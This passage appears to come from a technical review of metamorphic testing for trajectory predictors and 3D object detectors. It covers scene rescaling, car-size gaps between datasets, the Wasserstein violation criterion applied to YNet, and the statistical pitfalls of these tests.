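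Strides also become unrealistic. *The role of stride frequency for walk-to-run transition in humans* calculates stride length as speed divided by stride frequency. Someone walking at 1.29 metres per second with 0.9 strides per second has a stride of 1.43 metres. In the doubled scene with the clock slowed by 2, the same person takes 0.45 strides per second, each 2.87 metres long. A model that receives only a few positions per second might not detect the change, but one that also uses body poses could.

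Shrinking a scene fails for a different reason. At half size, people walk at 0.65 metres per second, which is slow but possible. However, a 90-centimetre doorway becomes 45 centimetres wide, about the width of a person's shoulders.

To test whether a predictor copes with larger spaces, it makes more sense to move only the distant surroundings and leave the walker's recorded path and speed unchanged. At 1.29 metres per second, a person covers 6.2 metres during a typical 4.8-second forecast. In this invariance test, moving a wall from 20 to 40 metres away should therefore have little effect on the prediction, as long as it doesn't change where the person is likely to be going.

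### Resized photos and stretched laser scans

Enlarging a photo makes a car in it look bigger, but that doesn't mean the photo now shows a bigger car. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, use the standard relationship between an object's height H, its distance D, the camera's focal length f in pixels, and its height h in the image:

h = fH/D.

With a focal length of 707 pixels, a car 1.53 metres high and 27 metres away is 40 pixels tall. Enlarging the photo by a factor of 1.2 makes it 48 pixels tall. Three changes to the real scene would have the same effect on the car:

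- A focal length of 848 pixels. Everything else in the photo would grow by the same factor.
- A distance of 22.5 metres. If the camera moved forward to get there, a building 100 metres away would grow by only 5%.
- A car 1.84 metres high. The road and buildings would not grow at all.

Only the longer focal length matches the enlarged photo as a whole. A detector that draws boxes on the image should make them 1.2 times as large, while a model that estimates real sizes should still give the car a height of 1.53 metres. If a model needs the focal length to estimate distance, the tester has to multiply the focal length by 1.2, and the estimate should stay at 27 metres. If the tester kept the old focal length, the right answer for the file would be 22.5 metres, and the tester would have broken the completeness premise.

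Confusing image size with distance can also distort a benchmark. In KITTI, a German driving dataset, a car counts as "easy" to detect only if it is more than 40 pixels tall and fully visible. When Wang, Chen and colleagues applied this rule to Waymo's dataset, 29.0% of the training cars counted as easy. When they replaced the pixel limit with a distance limit of 30 metres, only 10.7% did. Many distant cars had met the pixel limit because Waymo's cameras differ from KITTI's.

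#### Points in a laser scan

Laser scanners record positions in metres, so multiplying the coordinates changes the scene they describe. If a tester multiplies every coordinate by 1.1, with the sensor as the origin, a car 4 metres long and 20 metres away becomes 4.4 metres long and 22 metres away. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points on a surface facing the sensor are 7.0 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 7.7 centimetres at 22 metres. Scaling also stretches the 7.0-centimetre spacing to 7.7 centimetres, so the scaled scan is what the sensor would record in a world 10% larger, if it were also mounted 10% higher.

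Enlarging only the car, about its own centre, is less realistic. The car stays 20 metres away, but its points are 7.7 centimetres apart. A real car of that size and at that distance would have points 7.0 centimetres apart, and so return about 21% more of them. This could affect a detector, since *GBlobs* (2025) reports that differences in sensors, such as the number of beams, bias detectors towards the data they trained on.

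The detector may also contain fixed lengths. Kumar and Soni (2026), in *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)*, describe detectors trained on simulated scans to find road users in real ones. One of their networks divides the ground into cells 0.2 metres wide, so a 4-metre car spans 20 cells and a car 5% longer spans 21. They also discard points more than 40 metres from the sensor along either horizontal axis, so enlarging a scan can push objects near the edge out of the data. During training, they scaled scans by random factors between 0.95 and 1.05. A test within that range checks something the detectors were supposed to learn, whereas a factor of 1.5 is well outside the range they were trained on.

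### German cars and American cars

Metric rescaling is easier to justify for cars than for pedestrians, because the average car differs in size between countries. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared five driving datasets, including KITTI, from the area around Karlsruhe, and Waymo, from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. They also calculated averages from four years of car sales.

| Average car | Length | Width | Height |
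|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 3.89 m | 1.62 m | 1.53 m |
| Waymo | 4.80 m | 2.11 m | 1.79 m |
| German sales | 4.40 m | 1.79 m | 1.49 m |
| US sales | 5.15 m | 1.93 m | 1.75 m |

Waymo labels every kind of vehicle, including trucks, as a car, which probably accounts for some of the difference between the datasets. But the sales figures also show a gap of 75 centimetres in length. Pedestrian sizes differed less between the datasets.

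The researchers trained laser detectors on each dataset and tested them on the others. A detection counted only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, which is their shared volume divided by the total volume they cover, was more than 0.7. At this threshold, a detection can fail because of box size alone. The average KITTI car fills 9.6 cubic metres and the average Waymo car 18.1, so a Waymo-sized box placed perfectly around a KITTI-sized car has an overlap of 9.6/18.1 = 0.53 and fails.

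The table gives average precision, from 0 to 100, for the detector PointRCNN on cases of moderate difficulty.

| Trained on → tested on | No correction | True box sizes | Resized training cars | Trained on the test dataset's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.2 | 60.6 | 47.1 | 68.9 |
| KITTI → Waymo | 12.3 | 63.0 | 49.4 | 67.9 |

For the "true box sizes" column, the researchers gave every roughly located car its correct dimensions but left its position and direction as predicted. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the detectors had usually found the cars but misjudged their size. For the next column, they resized the cars in the training scans by the average difference in car size between the two datasets and trained the detector further. Simply subtracting that difference from the predicted boxes lowered the Waymo-to-KITTI score to 3.7. The detector was already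 making its boxes slightly smaller for smaller cars, so subtracting the full difference made them too small.

#### What later work found

Laser detectors have to estimate part of a car's size because the sensor measures only the near side. *CornerPoint3D* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the size problem with a newer detector, CenterPoint, which scored 13.1 when trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI. Training on randomly resized cars raised the score to 44.2, and matching the average car size in KITTI raised it to 56.7. Neither method made much difference from Waymo to nuScenes, where the cars are of similar size (16.7 without correction, 16.2 with random resizing and 18.0 with size matching).

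They also measured how well detectors locate the surfaces nearest the sensor, which matter most for avoiding a collision. For another detector, SECOND, random resizing increased the Waymo-to-KITTI score for whole boxes from 9.3 to 38.3, but the score for near surfaces only from 10.9 to 12.6. Much of the improvement therefore came from better estimates of the parts of the car hidden from the sensor.

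Recent systems still depend on typical sizes. Kumar and Soni's simulated trucks were about 8.5 metres long, while the real trucks and vans at their site were usually about 6 metres, so they made a training set with smaller vehicles. *MonoPRIO* (2026), a single-image detector, uses a stored set of typical car sizes, which its developers rebuilt from nuScenes data before testing it on that dataset. *AmodalBox* (2026), an automatic labelling system, uses a chatbot's estimate of the typical dimensions of each class. A single estimate for "car" will be inaccurate in some places if averages differ by almost a metre.

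Besides object size, datasets differ considerably in where objects are positioned around the vehicle, as *MAGneT-3D* (2026) shows. A detector can therefore perform poorly in a new country even if it estimates sizes accurately.

For a metamorphic test, a tester could enlarge a German car to American proportions and expect the detector's predicted box to grow with it. This test is within the detector's scope if its makers intend it for both countries. The average Waymo car is 23% longer, 30% wider and 17% higher than the average KITTI car, so scaling by a single factor would not quite reproduce the difference. When only the back of a car is visible, the scan contains little information about its length, so the tester should compare the near surfaces separately from the whole box.

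### The same steering at a different speed

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) scales a car's speed instead of distances and tests whether the car still steers the same way around an obstacle. The relation comes from Iqbal's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Metamorphic Relations for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems and Simulation Platforms*, whose tests found faults that software vendors confirmed.

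The relation has a sound geometric basis. At low speed, a car whose axles are a distance w apart follows a curve of radius R when its front wheels turn by an angle δ, where tan δ = w/R. The formula does not include speed, so a car with axles 2.8 metres apart needs an angle of 3.2 degrees to follow a curve of radius 50 metres at either 5 or 10 metres per second. The relation is therefore reasonable when the obstacle is stationary, the manoeuvre is gentle, the change of speed is modest and the car should take the same path both times.

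It fails, or needs adjusting, in several situations.

- **The tester compares steering at the same moment.** A car going twice as fast reaches each point of the path in half the time. Its steering should match at the same place on the road, not at the same second.
- **The tyres slip.** Sideways acceleration is v²/R, which on the 50-metre curve is 2 m/s² at 10 metres per second and 8 m/s² at 20. The second value is near the limit of grip on a dry road and beyond it on a wet one. Most cars also need a little more steering as sideways acceleration rises, even well below that limit.
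- **The faster car should drive differently.** Suppose a car moves 2 metres to the side over a distance of 40 metres. At 10 metres per second, this takes 4 seconds and needs a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s², first one way and then the other. Keeping the manoeuvre equally gentle at 20 metres per second takes 80 metres and about a quarter of the steering angle. Braking may be better still.
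- **The obstacle moves.** A car 40 metres from a crossing pedestrian arrives after 4 seconds at 10 metres per second, by which time the pedestrian has walked 5.2 metres. At 20 metres per second, the pedestrian has walked only 2.6 metres and may still be on the other side of the car's path. The right direction to steer could then be the opposite one.

The tester could speed up the pedestrian by the same factor, so that the two meet at the same place. But doubling the pedestrian's speed turns a walk into a run.

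Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared two versions of a driving system in simulation to find scenes where one version broke a relation by more than the other. They reran tests with large violations twice and used the median. In the group of relations that includes the speed relation, this removed 12 of 75 apparent differences between the versions. Rerunning filters out random variation in the simulator, but a violation caused by an unsuitable relation would appear every time.

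How they measure violations also affects what the test can catch. Their example formula for the size of a violation averages |a − b| − φ over all matched points in the two runs, where a and b are the matching outputs and φ is the tolerance. They allow for matching by methods that align shifted sequences, which would deal with the timing problem. But averaging can hide a brief swerve. Suppose the tolerance is 2 degrees, and the steering differs by 15 degrees for one second of a ten-second run and matches otherwise. The average difference is 1.5 degrees, so the formula gives no violation. A tester worried about swerves should also set a limit on the largest difference.

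### Choosing a scale range and a tolerance

A workable rule is to limit the scale factor by the fixed quantity it distorts first, then set the tolerance at least as large as the difference a correct model could produce at that factor.

The smallest obstacle that matters limits how far the resolution can be reduced. If a program shrinks the map by skipping pixels, a fence 5 original pixels wide is certain to survive only at factors of 0.2 or more. The test must also allow for rounding error. If a model places people on whole map pixels, rounding can shift them by up to half a map pixel along each axis, which is 2 original pixels at a factor of 0.25 and 2.5 at 0.2. Correct predictions at these two factors can therefore differ by up to 4.5 original pixels along each axis, or 13.5 centimetres if an original pixel covers 3 centimetres.

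For metric rescaling, the natural limit is the variation that exists in the world. Keeping the average walking speed within one standard deviation of the measured value requires

|s − 1| ≤ 0.19/1.29 = 0.15,

so s should lie between 0.85 and 1.15. Narrow doorways or close encounters may call for a smaller range.

The tolerance then has to allow for the walker's speed. The relation expects someone whose recorded speed has changed from v to sv to keep going at sv, but a sensible model might predict a partial or complete return to v. Over T seconds, the two answers can differ by up to |s − 1| · vT. With s = 1.15, v = 1.29 and T = 4.8, that is 0.93 metres. A tester who wants to detect errors of half a metre therefore needs a narrower range:

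|s − 1| ≤ 0.5/(1.29 × 4.8) = 0.08.

Any rounding or random variation in the model's output narrows it further. At s = 2, the tolerance would have to be 6.2 metres, the full distance the walker covered in the original scene.

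## How to decide that a model with many possible answers has failed

A tolerance of half a metre is easy to apply when the model returns one path for each scene. But many pedestrian predictors draw a new set of paths on each run, so their results differ even when the scene is unchanged. The tester has to work out how much of the difference between the source case and the follow-up case comes from the transformation and how much comes from chance.

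### Why equality is the wrong check

Suppose a predictor gives a walker at a fork a 40% chance of going left and a 60% chance of going right, and draws one path per run. In the mirrored scene, a flawless predictor gives 60% to the left and 40% to the right. After the tester mirrors the second path back, the two runs agree with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. A test that requires the two runs to agree would therefore fail this flawless predictor 48% of the time.

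Fixing the random seed so that both runs use the same random numbers makes the problem worse. Suppose the program draws a number r between 0 and 1 and picks the left branch whenever r is smaller than that branch's probability. If r is 0.3, it goes left in the original scene, where the probability is 0.4, and also in the mirrored scene, where it is 0.6. The second path becomes a right turn when the tester mirrors it back, so the runs disagree. They agree only if r lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the flawless predictor now fails 80% of the time.

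Comparing average paths doesn't work, because very different sets of paths can have the same average. If half the paths pass a hedge on the left and half pass it on the right, their average runs into the hedge, and so does the average for a model that predicts only paths into the hedge. The comparison has to cover the whole set of paths.

### Statistical metamorphic testing

In 2007, Guderlei and Mayer proposed a general solution they called statistical metamorphic testing, which replaces the equality check with a statistical hypothesis test. The tester runs the program several times and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the relation holds. If the p-value falls below a threshold, usually 0.05, the tester counts a violation. At that threshold, a correct program should fail about 5% of the time by chance.

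The idea of comparing outputs statistically came from work on programs whose output is random by design, such as simulations. Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007) also examined such programs in *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*. *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* applies the idea to image networks, which differ even when trained on the same data because their training starts from random weights. With a statistical comparison, the tester doesn't have to fix the seed.

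Yoo (2010), in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, measured how well this catches faults in a program that chooses which features to put in the next version of a piece of software within a budget. The program uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. The relation was that listing the features in a different order should not change how good the solutions are. Yoo ran the program 30 times on each order and compared the scores using a rank-sum test, which doesn't require them to follow a bell curve.

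Yoo then made 96 altered versions of the program and tested them on nine budgeting problems. Ten of the versions behaved like the original, and 86 were faulty. Depending on the problem, the method caught between 24 and 50 of the 86 faults. A simple time limit caught 22 of these, because those versions never finished running. The statistical comparison found between 2 and 28 of the other 64. Many of the missed faults amounted to poor settings, such as a search that cooled too quickly, and the program still found good solutions with them.

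Yoo's method flagged between 0 and 4 of the 10 harmless versions on each problem, or 11 out of 90 in total. This false-alarm rate of 12% is more than twice the nominal 5%, but it is a rough figure because the same ten versions appear in all nine problems. A p-value threshold is a target for the false-alarm rate, and the tester has to check whether the test meets it.

### The Wasserstein criterion

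To apply this approach to pedestrians, Spieker and colleagues needed a single number for how far apart two sets of paths are. They chose the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, because it measures the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another. For two sets of K paths, a₁, …, a_K and b₁, …, b_K, it pairs every path in one set with exactly one path in the other and looks for the pairing with the smallest average distance:

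W = min over all pairings π of (1/K) · (d(a₁, b_π(1)) + … + d(a_K, b_π(K))).

Here d is the distance between two individual paths, for example the average distance between their positions.

This example uses only the endpoints of paths, measured in metres to the right of a fork. One run ends at −4, −3 and 5, and another at 4, −4 and −2. Compared in the order listed, the endpoints differ by 8, 1 and 7 metres. The best pairing matches −4 with −4, −3 with −2, and 5 with 4, so W is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67 metres. If a third run ends at −4, −3 and −2, its distance from the first is 7/3 = 2.33 metres, because an endpoint on the right branch must be paired with one on the left. W doesn't depend on the order of the paths, but it increases when a whole option is lost.

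With 20 paths there are about 2.4 billion billion pairings, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all. The calculation is harder for full probability distributions in more than one dimension. *Generating Synthetic Ground Truth Distributions for Multi-step Trajectory Prediction* (2024) uses an approximation and still reports a considerable increase in computing time. In favor of the measure, it argues that the value means something by itself, since a perfect prediction scores 0. The paper's example predictor scored 0.47 on this measure and −0.74 on the usual alternative, which is based on the probability that the model assigned to the true outcome and is useful only for comparing models.

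Two finite sets of paths rarely have a distance of 0, even if the same model produced both from the same input. Spieker and colleagues therefore measure the ordinary variation between runs first. They call the result the Wasserstein Violation Criterion. It works as follows:

1. Run the model N times on the source case.
2. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between every pair of runs.
3. Find the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these distances.
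4. Transform the scene and run the model on it once.
5. Apply the same transformation to the outputs of the source runs, so that all the paths are in the same frame.
6. Calculate the distance D between the follow-up run and each transformed source run, and use a z-test to decide whether D is unusually large compared with μ and σ.

Suppose the distances between source runs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the follow-up run is 14 away from one of the source runs. Then

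z = (14 − 10)/2 = 2.

On a bell curve, the probability of a value at least this far above the mean is 0.023, or 0.046 if equally extreme values below the mean are also counted. Both probabilities are below 0.05, so the comparison counts as a violation.

A two-sided test has a different cut-off, and it would also make a distance of 6 a violation, even though the follow-up run is then closer to the source run than the source runs usually are to one another. The one-sided test therefore suits the purpose better, and its cut-off in the example is 13.3. Spieker and colleagues don't specify which test they used.

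The tester must also divide by the standard deviation of the individual distances. Many statistics programs divide by the standard error of the mean instead, which is 2/√28 = 0.38 for 28 distances with a standard deviation of 2. A distance of 10.8 would then count as a violation, even though it is well within the ordinary variation.

Each test case gives N comparisons, one between the follow-up run and each source run. If N = 8 and the distances are 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 14, 15 and 16, five of them exceed the cut-off, and the test case adds five violations out of eight comparisons to the total. The published rates are therefore shares of comparisons, not of scenes.

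The rule is statistical so that the cut-off adapts to each scene and walker. A small change counts as a failure on a narrow footpath, where the source runs hardly vary, but only a large change counts at a busy junction, where they vary widely.

### Testing YNet on the Stanford campus

Spieker and colleagues tested one model, YNet, using its developers' published weights. *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Mangalam, An and colleagues, 2020) describes the model, which is designed to predict where a walker is heading before it predicts the route. The network produces a probability map of the walker's final position. The program picks 20 goals from this map, and another part of the network predicts a path to each.

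The way the program picks its 20 goals matters for the test. It draws 10,000 points from the probability map, removes those where the probability is below 1% of the peak, and sorts the rest into 19 clusters, whose centres become the first 19 goals. The last goal is a weighted average position meant to approximate the most likely one. Mangalam and colleagues introduced this step because 20 independent draws would waste some attempts on nearly identical or improbable goals. In 30-second forecasts, it cut the best-of-20 final displacement error from 87.0 to 66.7 pixels.

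Cluster centres computed from 10,000 points should vary less between runs than 20 independent draws would. This makes σ small, so the criterion can detect small changes in the output.

The test scenes came from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead recordings of more than 11,000 pedestrians on the university's campus. YNet had not been trained on these scenes. Short forecasts used 3.2 seconds of past movement to predict the next 4.8 seconds, and long forecasts used 5 seconds to predict the next 30. Each run produced 20 paths. Spieker and colleagues set N to 8, so every test case had 28 distances between source runs and 8 comparisons with the follow-up run. They rescaled the scenes by factors of 0.2 and 0.3, close enough to the default of 0.25 to keep the input similar to YNet's training data.

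Every pedestrian in the dataset has a recorded future path, so the paper could compare its criterion with four others that require one. These four apply a z-test to the change in either ADE, the average distance from the recorded path, or FDE, the final distance from it. Two use the best of the 20 predicted paths, and two use the mean over all 20. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each criterion counted as violations.

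| Forecast and transformation | Wasserstein | Best-of-20 ADE | Best-of-20 FDE | Mean ADE | Mean FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 s, mirrored (vertical axis) | 61.0 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 65.2 | 64.4 |
| 4.8 s, mirrored (horizontal axis) | 61.9 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 64.6 | 63.5 |
| 4.8 s, rescaled | 71.1 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 75.6 | 74.1 |
| 30 s, mirrored (vertical axis) | 33.6 | 42.7 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 35.6 |
| 30 s, mirrored (horizontal axis) | 33.6 | 39.3 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 32.5 |
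| 30 s, rescaled | 44.1 | 40.8 | 33.2 | 48.0 | 43.3 |

The rates for mirroring are surprisingly high, given that Mangalam and colleagues had already trained YNet on mirrored scenes. They used eight versions of every scene, made by flipping it and turning it in steps of 90 degrees. This training also makes a side preference among Stanford's pedestrians an unlikely cause, because it included every recorded path in both orientations. It may explain why the two directions of mirroring gave almost the same rates, and why rescaling did worse, since none of the eight versions was enlarged or reduced.

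#### Why best-of-20 found fewer violations in short forecasts

In short forecasts, the best-of-20 criteria found fewer than half as many mirror violations as the other criteria. Spieker and colleagues attribute the gap to the short horizon, which leaves the sampled paths less room to vary. When 20 paths cover a small area, one of them nearly always passes close to the recorded path, wherever the other 19 go.

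The table illustrates this with five endpoints on a line. The recorded endpoint is at 1, and the tester has already mapped the follow-up outputs back.

| | Endpoints | Smallest error | Mean error | Wasserstein distance from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −8, −4, 0, 4, 8 | 1 | 5.0 | – |
| Follow-up, twice as spread out | −16, −8, 0, 8, 16 | 1 | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| Follow-up, shifted to the right | −6, −2, 2, 6, 10 | 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

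Doubling the spread of the predicted paths almost doubles the mean error, but the smallest error stays the same because the middle path hasn't moved. In a 30-second forecast, the same number of paths has to cover a much larger area, and the nearest one may be far from the recorded path. A change to the whole set is then more likely to change the smallest error too. Indeed, in long forecasts best-of-20 ADE detected more mirror violations than the Wasserstein criterion did.

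The last row shows a change that neither error detects. The shifted endpoints are the mirror image of the source endpoints about the recorded one, so each is the same distance from it as before, but on the opposite side. The same can happen with a model that always veers left. If the real walker went straight on, mirroring the scene leaves the model's error unchanged. But once the tester maps the mirrored scene's forecast back, it veers right, while the original forecast veers left. A mirror test should find this fault, but the tester can see it only by comparing the two forecasts directly.

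#### Does the criterion agree with the recorded paths?

The Wasserstein rates are close to the mean-error rates in all six rows, and Spieker and colleagues conclude that their criterion is about as effective as one that needs recorded paths. Similar rates could come from different scenes, so they also checked the Wasserstein results against the mean-error results, which they treated as correct, and found substantial agreement.

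However, two criteria can agree by chance. If one flags 61.0% of comparisons at random and the other flags 65.2% at random, they agree 0.610 × 0.652 + 0.390 × 0.348 = 53% of the time. For the long forecasts, the figure is 54%. Only accuracy above these values is informative. Agreement also doesn't show that the violations are real faults, because both criteria rely on a small number of repeated runs. If those runs understated the ordinary variation, both criteria would flag too many violations.

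Raising the p-value threshold improved the agreement in short forecasts but reduced it in long ones, so Spieker and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold for each setting. A tester without recorded paths could not measure this agreement and would need another way to calibrate the test.

### How far to trust the violation rates

A rate of 61% is impressive only if a transformation that changes nothing would give a rate near 5%, and several features of the procedure make that uncertain.

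**The 28 distances are not 28 independent measurements.** They come from only eight runs, and each run takes part in seven distances. Suppose seven runs are all 9 apart, and the eighth is 14 from each of them. The 21 distances of 9 and the 7 distances of 14 have a mean of 10.25 and a standard deviation of 2.2, much like the example above. Without the eighth run, the mean would be 9 and the standard deviation 0. A single run can thus create nearly all the variation that the tester uses to judge the follow-up run. If such runs are rare, eight repeats will often contain none, and σ will be too small.

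**All eight comparisons share one follow-up run.** If that run is unusual by chance, it will be far from every source run and count as up to eight violations. This doesn't necessarily raise the average violation rate, but it makes the rate less certain than it would be if the comparisons were independent. A thousand test cases give 8,000 comparisons but only a thousand independent follow-up runs.

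**One follow-up run is too few for a test at the 5% level unless the distances follow a bell curve.** If the transformation has no effect, the eight source runs and the follow-up run are interchangeable once they are in the same frame. The follow-up run therefore has a one in nine chance (11%) of being the furthest from the rest, so a test that only ranks the runs by distance can't reach the 0.05 threshold. The z-test can reach it by assuming a bell curve, but that assumption is doubtful because distances can't be negative and may occasionally be very large.

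Yoo's design avoids the last two problems by running both cases equally often. With eight runs of each, a tester could use a permutation test. The tester calculates the average distance between source and follow-up runs, then repeats the calculation for every other way of dividing the 16 runs into two groups of eight. There are 12,870 divisions in all. If fewer than 5% of them give an average as large as the real one, the difference is significant, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution. This takes 16 runs of the model instead of 9. A tester who can make only one follow-up run would need at least 19 source runs to keep the chance of the follow-up run being furthest from the rest to no more than one in twenty.

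#### Distances in different units

Rescaling, unlike mirroring, changes distances. In the published procedure, the tester applies the transformation to the source outputs after calculating μ and σ. If the outputs are in pixels of the reduced map, a factor of 0.3 makes all follow-up distances 20% larger than at the default of 0.25, and a factor of 0.2 makes them 20% smaller.

| Distance in the source's units | At factor 0.2 | At factor 0.3 |
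|---|---|---|
| 12 (z = 1, no violation) | 9.6 (z = −0.2, no violation) | 14.4 (z = 2.2, violation) |
| 14 (z = 2, violation) | 11.2 (z = 0.6, no violation) | 16.8 (z = 3.4, violation) |

With μ = 10 and σ = 2 as before, the change of units alone creates one violation and hides another. YNet's code enlarges its predictions to the original image size before scoring them. If Spieker and colleagues compared the paths after that step, as they may well have, their rescaling results don't have this problem. Either way, converting every path back to original pixels before calculating distances avoids it.

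#### Measuring the false-alarm rate

The most useful addition would be a control with an unchanged scene. The tester runs the source case a ninth time and applies the same procedure to this run as to a follow-up, so any violation is a false alarm. If the control's violation rate is 5%, most of the 61% reflects a real effect of mirroring, but if it is 40%, most of the 61% could be ordinary variation. Spieker and colleagues report no such control, so their rates can't be read as the share of predictions that mirroring changes.

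The control takes little work, and other testers use versions of it. Duran and colleagues applied a transformation that changes nothing before they tested their pose estimator. *Metamorphic Testing of Learned Spatial Surrogates for Transit Accessibility* (2026) tests a network that predicts the benefits of changes to public transport. Each of its 50 sets of scenes contains a reference scene, a modified one and a control. In one of its eight relations, the bus stops stay visible on the map but the connections between them disappear, which should reduce the predicted benefit.

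The comparison between mirroring and rescaling is more reliable than either rate alone. Both tests used the same model, scenes and procedure, apart from the possible change of units, so a high false-alarm rate should affect them about equally. The rescaling rate was about 10 percentage points higher in both settings.

### A significant difference may be too small to matter

A z-score compares a difference with the model's usual variation, not with the size of anything in the street. Suppose there are two models and one pixel covers 3 centimetres of ground.

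| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between source runs | 0.5 pixels | 60 pixels |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 pixels | 20 pixels |
| Distance of the follow-up run | 0.8 pixels | 90 pixels |
| z | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Result | violation | no violation |
| Distance beyond the usual variation | 0.9 centimetres | 90 centimetres |

The steady model fails for a change of less than a centimetre, while the erratic one passes with a change of nearly a metre. A developer could reduce a model's violation rate by making its output more random.

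This effect may account for much of the gap in violation rates between short and long forecasts. YNet had about half as many mirror violations in 30-second forecasts as in 4.8-second ones, but the longer forecasts were much less accurate. Mangalam and colleagues report best-of-20 average errors of 7.9 pixels for short forecasts and 47.9 for long ones. They also made the long forecasts more varied by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the map of likely goals, from 1.0 to 1.8. With more variation between runs, the same change in the output gives a smaller z-score. The lower violation rate is therefore not evidence that YNet handles mirrored scenes better over longer periods.

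A safer rule fails a model only if the difference is statistically significant and D − μ, the distance beyond the usual variation, exceeds a limit δ that the tester sets in advance. If errors of half a metre matter, δ is about 17 pixels at 3 centimetres per pixel. The steady model passes. The erratic model also passes because its difference is not significant, but the tester should record that result as inconclusive and run the model more times. With enough runs, an average difference of 90 centimetres would be statistically significant.

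Robot testers already set limits of this kind. When *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* reverses an instruction, from "Pick the apple" to "Don't pick the apple", the robot's trajectory must change by a minimum distance that represents a meaningful difference. These limits are still a matter of judgement. The public transport study describes its thresholds as "operational conventions, not physical constants", and so are δ and 0.05.

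#### When the average hides the danger

Even a sensible δ can miss a dangerous change, because the Wasserstein distance is an average over all the paths. Suppose 2 of a pedestrian's 20 predicted paths enter the road in the source case and 8 do in the follow-up case. If each of the six changed paths moves by one metre and the rest stay where they were, W is 6/20 = 0.3 metres. That is below a δ of 0.5 metres, but a self-driving car might brake for the second forecast and not for the first. A tester concerned with collisions should also compare how many predicted paths enter the road in each case.

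With YNet, these counts are not probabilities, because clustering puts more goals in likely areas but not in proportion to their likelihood. If two areas of equal size have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the average squared distance between points and cluster centres is smallest when the goals are divided in proportion to the square roots of those probabilities, or about 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. About a quarter of the goals would then lie in the area with a probability of only 10%. The Wasserstein distance weights all 20 paths equally, so a test of YNet exaggerates changes in unlikely paths and understates changes in likely ones.

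### Relations that predict a change

In a 2025 study in *Information and Software Technology*, Spieker and colleagues extended the method to five relations. Three involve mirroring, rotating and rescaling the whole scene. The other two alter only the map, either by changing the class of an area, for example from pavement to grass, or by adding an obstacle. Both map changes should affect the predicted paths in a foreseeable way.

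A large distance between the two sets of paths is a violation when a tester mirrors a scene, but a small distance is the violation when the tester changes the map, for example by putting a wall across the route that most of the predicted paths follow. A small distance then means that the wall has apparently not affected the predictions. A z-test result that is not significant isn't enough to establish this, because the runs may vary too much for the test to detect the wall's effect.

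The tester also has to choose the obstacle's position carefully. A wall behind the walker should change the predictions very little, and a wall across a path that only 1 of the 20 predictions follows should change the average distance only slightly. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* sets a lower and an upper limit on the change for a similar relation, in which the target object moves. A change below the lower limit means the robot has not adapted enough, and one above the upper limit means it has overreacted. The limits allow some leeway because the reach and joints of a robot arm prevent its path from shifting by exactly as much as the object. Tests with pedestrians need leeway too, because pedestrians can pass a wall on either side.

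For an obstacle such as a wall, a tester can also check in a single run, without statistics, that no predicted path goes through it. This check won't reveal an overreaction, such as every path turning back, so it complements the comparison of distributions.

#### Wasserstein or Hellinger

Spieker and colleagues propose the Hellinger distance as an alternative to the Wasserstein distance. It compares the probabilities that two forecasts assign to the same places. If a forecast divides the ground into cells and gives cell i the probability pᵢ, while the other forecast gives it qᵢ, then

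H = √(1 − (√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)).

H is 0 when the forecasts are identical and 1 when they have no cell in common. At a fork, reversing a forecast of 60% left and 40% right gives H = 0.14, while reversing one of 90% left and 10% right gives H = 0.63.

The formula for H doesn't include the distance between the cells. If the exits of the fork are 10 metres apart, the change from 60–40 to 40–60 moves a fifth of the probability by 10 metres, so the Wasserstein distance is 2 metres. If the exits are 5 metres apart, it is 1 metre, but H is 0.14 in both cases. If a forecast puts all its probability in one cell and a rounding error moves it to the next, H is 1, the same as if the walker had been sent to the far side of the square, whereas the Wasserstein distance is the width of one cell.

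The Wasserstein distance is the safer choice for mirroring and rescaling, because small misalignments are common in these tests. The Hellinger distance is better for comparing forecasts of which of several exits the walker will take, if the cells are large enough to cover a whole exit. It has no units, so differences in pixel size don't matter as long as the cells cover the same areas of ground in both forecasts.

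A tester could also apply either distance directly to YNet's map of likely goals. The network calculates this map before the program draws any random points, so the same input should always give the same map. The tester could therefore mirror the second map back and compare it with the first, without repeated runs or a z-test for the goals. Even tiny differences would show up reliably, so the tester would have to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

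## Whether people behave the same in a mirrored scene

A statistical test can establish that a model treats a scene and its mirror image differently. That difference is a fault only if people would treat the two scenes alike, and in some situations they don't. People who meet head-on tend to pass on the right in France and on the left in Japan. In both Spain and Japan, people wandering without a destination tend to circle counterclockwise. The choice of passing side looks like a convention because it varies between countries, while the counterclockwise circling looks like a property of human bodies or brains.

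### Passing on the right in Bordeaux

Moussaïd and colleagues measured side preference in the same experiment that gave them the walking speeds used earlier. The corridor was 7.88 metres long and 1.75 metres wide, and the 40 volunteers, aged 18 to 30, did three tasks:

- One person walked back and forth alone for three minutes.
- One person stood still in the middle while another walked back and forth past them.
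- Two people set off from opposite ends on a signal, so that they met in the middle.

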